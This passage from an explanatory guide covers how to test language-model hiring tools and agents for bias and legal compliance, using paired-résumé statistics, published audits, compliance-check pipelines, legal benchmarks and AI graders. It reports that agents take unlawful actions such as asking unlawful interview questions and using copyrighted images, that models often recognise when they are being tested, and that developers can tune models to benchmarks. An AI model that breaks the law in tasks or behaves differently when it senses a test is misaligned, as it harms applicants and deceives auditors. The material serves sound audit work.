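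Privilege gives test results less protection when a law requires companies to report or document them. An employer can't withhold the audit summary that New York City requires it to publish, and a developer can't leave the required test reports out of its EU technical documentation. Colorado's law is less clear because it requires vendors to disclose known limitations but also protects information that other laws shield from disclosure. A vendor whose lawyers discovered a disparity could argue that it may withhold the finding from the retail chain, even though the chain could be sued over the disparity.

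## Testing generative models and agents

Suppose the retail chain replaces its CV-scoring tool with a large language model, the kind of AI system that powers ChatGPT and produces text from written instructions. The model summarises applications, drafts interview questions and answers applicants' messages. Later the chain lets it work as an agent, which can also take actions such as booking interviews or sending rejections. The chain's legal duties stay the same, but most of the tests described so far need a score or a decision for each applicant.

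### What changes when a system writes or acts

A written summary doesn't select or reject anyone, so it has no selection rate. A tester has to measure something else, and that choice can determine the result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five language models assess male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills. The models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8% on average depending on the model and its assigned role, and their written recommendations described the women in warmer and less assertive terms. A tester who looked only at the jobs the models suggested would have found little difference, because the share that were managerial was nearly the same for men and women.

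The same model also has many uses, so a developer's tests on marketing text reveal little about how it handles CVs. Its answers can vary between runs because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation may remain even at zero.

The deployer can also change the system's behaviour through its prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) and the documents and tools it connects. If a recruiter adds "prefer candidates with steady careers" to the prompt, every later candidate summary may change even if the developer changes nothing. The deployer therefore needs to test its own configuration.

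### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that are identical except for the name or another sign of group membership. A company can run this test before launch, without data on real applicants' race or sex.

Suppose the chain asks the model whether to interview each candidate in 1,000 pairs of résumés. In each pair, version A has a name common among white Americans, and version B has one common among Black Americans.

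| | B selected | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A selected | 340 | 60 |
| A rejected | 30 | 570 |

The model selects 40% of the A versions and 37% of the B versions. The impact ratio is 0.925, which passes the four-fifths rule. The two-sample z-test finds no significant difference either (z = 1.4), but it treats the 2,000 résumés as unrelated people. McNemar's test takes account of the pairing by using only the pairs with different answers:

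χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model selected only version A, and c is the number in which it selected only version B. If the name gave neither version an advantage, each of these 90 pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The tool is therefore responding to the name, even though it passes the four-fifths rule.

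Such a response could amount to disparate treatment, which the four-fifths rule does not excuse. A plaintiff would still have to connect the pattern to a real decision by the employer.

McNemar's test can also miss a problem. If the 90 pairs with different answers had split 45 to 45, χ² would be zero. The name might still matter, but in opposite directions for different jobs, or the answers might vary at random. The chain can distinguish these by submitting pairs of identical résumés. If about 9% of those pairs also get different answers, random variation is the likely explanation. Random variation would not be discrimination, but it would be hard to defend as a way to choose staff.

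### What a name stands for

Keita and colleagues note that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that responds to a name may be responding to perceived social class. Testers can reduce this problem by using many names per group and checking that no single name drives the result. A name can also fail to suggest the intended group, in which case the test may find no difference because the model didn't associate the name with that group.

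Real applicants reveal their background in other ways, such as by listing membership in a society for Black engineers. Keita and colleagues therefore added pronouns, affiliations and descriptive phrases to their résumés and asked four models to identify the group. The models identified the intended group for at least 98.5% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but for only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. The figure for white versions was low mostly because the models answered that they could not tell.

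Adding more signals makes a résumé more realistic but the result harder to interpret. The male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Part of the original gap therefore came from wording that a real woman might not use.

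A paired test, like other tests with invented CVs, can't detect a penalty for something both versions of a CV share, so the chain still needs to compare outcomes for real applicants.

### Recent audits of language models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on paired applications for real entry-level job postings in the United States. In each pair, one candidate had a white-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, answering "yes" or "no" to whether it would advance each candidate to a phone interview. The table shows five of the models.

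| Model | Release | Only the white-sounding name selected | Only the Black-sounding name selected | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points, favouring white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.0 points, favouring Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.2 points, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.1 points, not significant |
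| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.6 points, favouring Black names |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, seven significantly favoured Black-sounding names after a correction for the number of models, and none significantly favoured white-sounding ones. An employer can't treat this bias as legally safe, because Title VII protects white applicants too. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but only one of their models dates from 2023. They suggest that later training against bias caused the change, but their experiment didn't test that explanation.

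The race gaps were all small enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest, with an impact ratio of about 0.93. The gap was wider in a parallel test of sex, where Claude 3 Haiku selected women 5.8 percentage points more often than men. If its reported selection rate of 25% is the average for both, the impact ratio for men was about 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

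GPT-oss-120b's results show why a tester should look beyond the average gap. Its answers differed in 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total, but the differences almost cancelled out in the average. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treat the answers as deterministic. If the answers were deterministic, changing the name caused all of these differences. But some may be random, which repeating identical requests would have revealed.

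Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles in each field, varied the names to suggest four racial groups and both sexes, and asked the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error well below one point.

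This result is reassuring for the five models as a group, but it is based on few profiles, and one model could still have a small undetected gap. The hiring test was also the most sensitive. To check the method, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They reliably recovered the larger ones but could not distinguish the smallest from zero.

They also found that the design of a test can affect the rankings as much as the names do. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any racial group gained or lost. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them as equal. These ties may reflect the otherwise identical content, because the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. But when asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described a fairness or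 bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates' qualifications varied. The chain should therefore vary the order of the candidates and mix its test pairs with ordinary applications.

### Governance-as-Code

Software teams often run automatic tests whenever someone changes a program, and block the release if a test fails. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes testing compliance with the EU AI Act in the same way. It identifies seven gaps between the Act's requirements and generative systems.

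| Articles | What the requirement takes for granted | What happens with a generative system |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | The same input gives the same output | Answers vary, and the system may retrieve different documents each time |
| 11 and 53, training data | The company can document its data | It relies on the model developer's summary, while its own document collection changes daily |
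| 9, continuous risk management | Important changes are easy to recognise | A new prompt or document index changes behaviour but not the model |
| 14, human oversight | A person has time to intervene | An agent may finish several steps within two seconds |
| 15, robustness | Errors are easy to define and count | The range of possible answers is unlimited |
| 9, foreseeable risks | The developer can list the risks in advance | Some abilities appear unexpectedly |
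| 10, bias | There is a fixed outcome to compare | Bias may lie in tone, caution or level of detail |

They address these gaps with 43 pass-or-fail checks, of which 29 run before a release and 14 monitor the system in use. Each check records its result under the relevant article. For robustness, the company sets a minimum success rate against attacks:

threshold = the higher of (minimum level) and (documented level − permitted decline)

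Suppose a developer's documentation states that a chatbot resists 92% of attacks. The company permits a decline of 5 points, to 87%, and a published benchmark suggests a minimum of 85%. The threshold is the higher of the two, 87%, so a new version that resists only 84% can't go live. The company records where each figure came from so that an authority can challenge it. The minimum is the most important figure, because without it a developer that documents weak performance would get a low threshold. Until a harmonised standard sets a minimum, the company has to choose and defend one.

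Another check compares a digital fingerprint of the chatbot's document collection with the one from the last assessment. If they differ, the system needs a new assessment, even if nobody has changed the model.

The bias check repeats a request with different details about the user's age, income, region or gender, and compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious the advice is and how many concrete figures it contains. The system passes if no feature differs significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Companies can therefore pass more easily by testing less, because a real difference is less likely to be significant with 20 requests than with 500. The check would be stronger if it required a minimum number of requests.

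Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems and compared the results with experts' manual audits. The first was an advisory chatbot that answers 12,000 questions a day and falls into the Act's high-risk category for credit assessment. The checks found the same eight problems as the experts. For example, updates to the chatbot's documents had raised its rate of false answers from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks, and 8% of attacks made it give prohibited advice. The checks took 18 hours, including 14 hours of human review of the failures, compared with 72 hours for the manual audit. In the second system, which wrote marketing text, both methods found the same four problems.

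Matching the experts doesn't prove that either method found everything, and two systems are a small sample. The results also depend on Paul and Nandy's reading of the Act. They wrote for the old deadline of August 2026, but the chatbot would now have until December 2027 to fix its high-risk failures. They warn that passing the checks doesn't replace legal judgement.

### Bias in everyday tasks

Regulators concentrate on decisions about jobs, credit and similar matters, but people also use agents for shopping, travel and messages. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in such everyday tasks. The researchers took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a choice between two reasonable actions for each. The model then made each choice while playing 20 different characters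 from each racial, gender or political group.

Researchers found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In one, 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels, such as an online booking system, less often than white, Black and Asian ones (40% against 57%). An agent that assumed this about a real user might send a text message where a written request would have left evidence for a later complaint.

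The 506 cases don't show how common bias is, because the researchers were searching for it and could replace a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant difference. But chance can't explain most of the results. Four attempts at the 5% level would produce a false alarm for at most about 19% of the combinations of activity and group type, and the researchers found a case for 63%. Two other models also reproduced the direction of the differences in more than 90% of the 306 cases retested.

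Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 American adults which of two cases more urgently needed review, and collected 8,010 choices. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Their combined choices still ranked 36 cases clearly above average in urgency and 34 clearly below. Participants prioritized high-stakes situations and cases in which every character in a group acted alike. The size of the disparity affected their choices only for political groups.

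Some participants dismissed a disparity because it matched their own stereotypes. One accepted that female characters would sound an alarm at a stranger's visit, while another objected that this made women look fearful. A crowd can point out cases that auditors would overlook, but its votes can't determine which disparities are harmful or unlawful. The experiment also had the model play members of a group, and how it plays them may differ from how an agent treats a user from that group.

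### Whether the system itself obeys the law

An agent's own actions may be unlawful, for example if it sends one applicant's medical details to another employer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) calls for AI systems that follow the legal rules a person would have to follow in the same position. It distinguishes knowing the law from complying with it, since a model that passes a bar exam may still act unlawfully. The paper recommends testing agents with different tools and temperature settings and comparing them with people doing the same tasks. It treats legal compliance as a minimum, because lawful conduct can still be unsafe or unethical.

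COMPL-AI, published in 2024, was one of the first attempts to turn the AI Act into tests for language models. It matched the Act's requirements to existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Newer benchmarks test whether a model follows a specific law when it has the chance to break it.

*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) is the most relevant study for the retail chain. It had 18 models each choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal law. With only a job description, no model chose more than 6.6% unlawful questions on average. *HireWatch* then added a memo stating that the company's insurer required candidates to have no pre-existing medical conditions. GPT-4o-mini's share of unlawful questions rose to 41.7%, well above the 25% expected from random selection, while the newer GPT-5.4's share was only 0.6%. Instructions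 to follow the law reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The chain should therefore test its system with the kind of instructions that a hurried or badly informed manager might write.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents follow EU law. It gave seven models 600 harmless-looking requests in areas including data protection, consumer protection and discrimination. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. Software compared the agent's actions with a list of legal and illegal options, so the scoring needed no AI grader. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully 55% of the time, and the worst 38%. Adding the text of the relevant laws to Gemini's instructions made almost no difference. These models are now old, and the scores leave out every attempt in which the agent didn't use the necessary tool, which was about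 70% of attempts in one area.

Simple instructions worked better in *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), which tests whether agents comply with copyright law. Eleven models picked images for websites, merchandise and presentations from a collection in which half were free to use. Claude 4.5 Opus picked a restricted image in about 38% of attempts, and in about 11% when the prompt mentioned copyright. For people without legal training, the rate fell from 36% to about 2%. Picking at random would give a rate of 50%, roughly that of the worst model, Llama-4-Scout. In about 45 of 100 sampled violations, the agent had never opened the file with the copyright notice. A deployer could prevent many of these violations by making the agent check that file before it submits an image.

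### Benchmark scores and AI graders as evidence

Suppose the chain's vendor reports that its agent acts lawfully in 98% of benchmark tasks. Few laws permit violations in 2% of cases. At that rate, an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a month would break the law 200 times a month. The actual rate may well differ, because the benchmark used a different prompt, tools and tasks. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known benchmark without improving its conduct elsewhere.

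The answer key contains legal judgements too. Three attorneys reviewed each unlawful question in *HireWatch*, and all three agreed on only 32 of the 50. Some thought that asking a particular question was not itself a violation but could be evidence of discriminatory intent. Scoring rules can affect the results as much. Across all attempts, 2.47% of the questions Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose were unlawful, but the figure was only 0.10% when Nghiem and colleagues counted just the attempts in which it selected exactly 25 questions, as instructed.

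Many evaluations use a second AI model to grade the answers, because lawyers can't read thousands of them. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter et al., 2025) compared ten such graders with legal experts on 120 excerpts of technical documentation, rated from 1 to 5 for compliance with the EU AI Act. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert rating on all but seven excerpts. But o3 mini rated 54% of the excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 2% lower, so a company that used it would often get a more favourable verdict than the experts would give.

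The experts agreed only moderately. For one excerpt about credit scoring, their ratings were 1, 5 and 5. An AI grader that matches the median of such ratings reproduces a typical opinion, which a court might not share. The excerpts were also fictional, written by a language model. Even a perfect grader of documentation would assess only a company's description of its system, not the system's behavior.

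AI graders may be least reliable on text written by AI, which is what a company testing a chatbot needs them to grade. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal problems, an AI grader passed a test of whether it could substitute for an expert on answers written by people, but failed it on answers written by AI. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam higher marks than the official committee did, and largely missed the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found.

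Checks on AI graders often use small samples. The compliance benchmark *EADC* (2026) compared its AI grader's scores with human scores on 36 responses and found close agreement. If a grader makes a serious mistake on 2% of responses, a sample of 36 has a 48% chance of including none of those mistakes.

A grader can also get the overall violation rate nearly right while misjudging individual answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbot answers break the law. A grader catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 19 lawful answers. Its total of 49 is close to the true number, but it has missed 20 violations. If the chain's lawyers review only the flagged answers, they will find the 19 false alarms but none of the missed violations. To find those, they also need to read a random sample of the answers that the grader passed. There are 951 such answers, including the 20 violations, so the lawyers would have to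 read about 130 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
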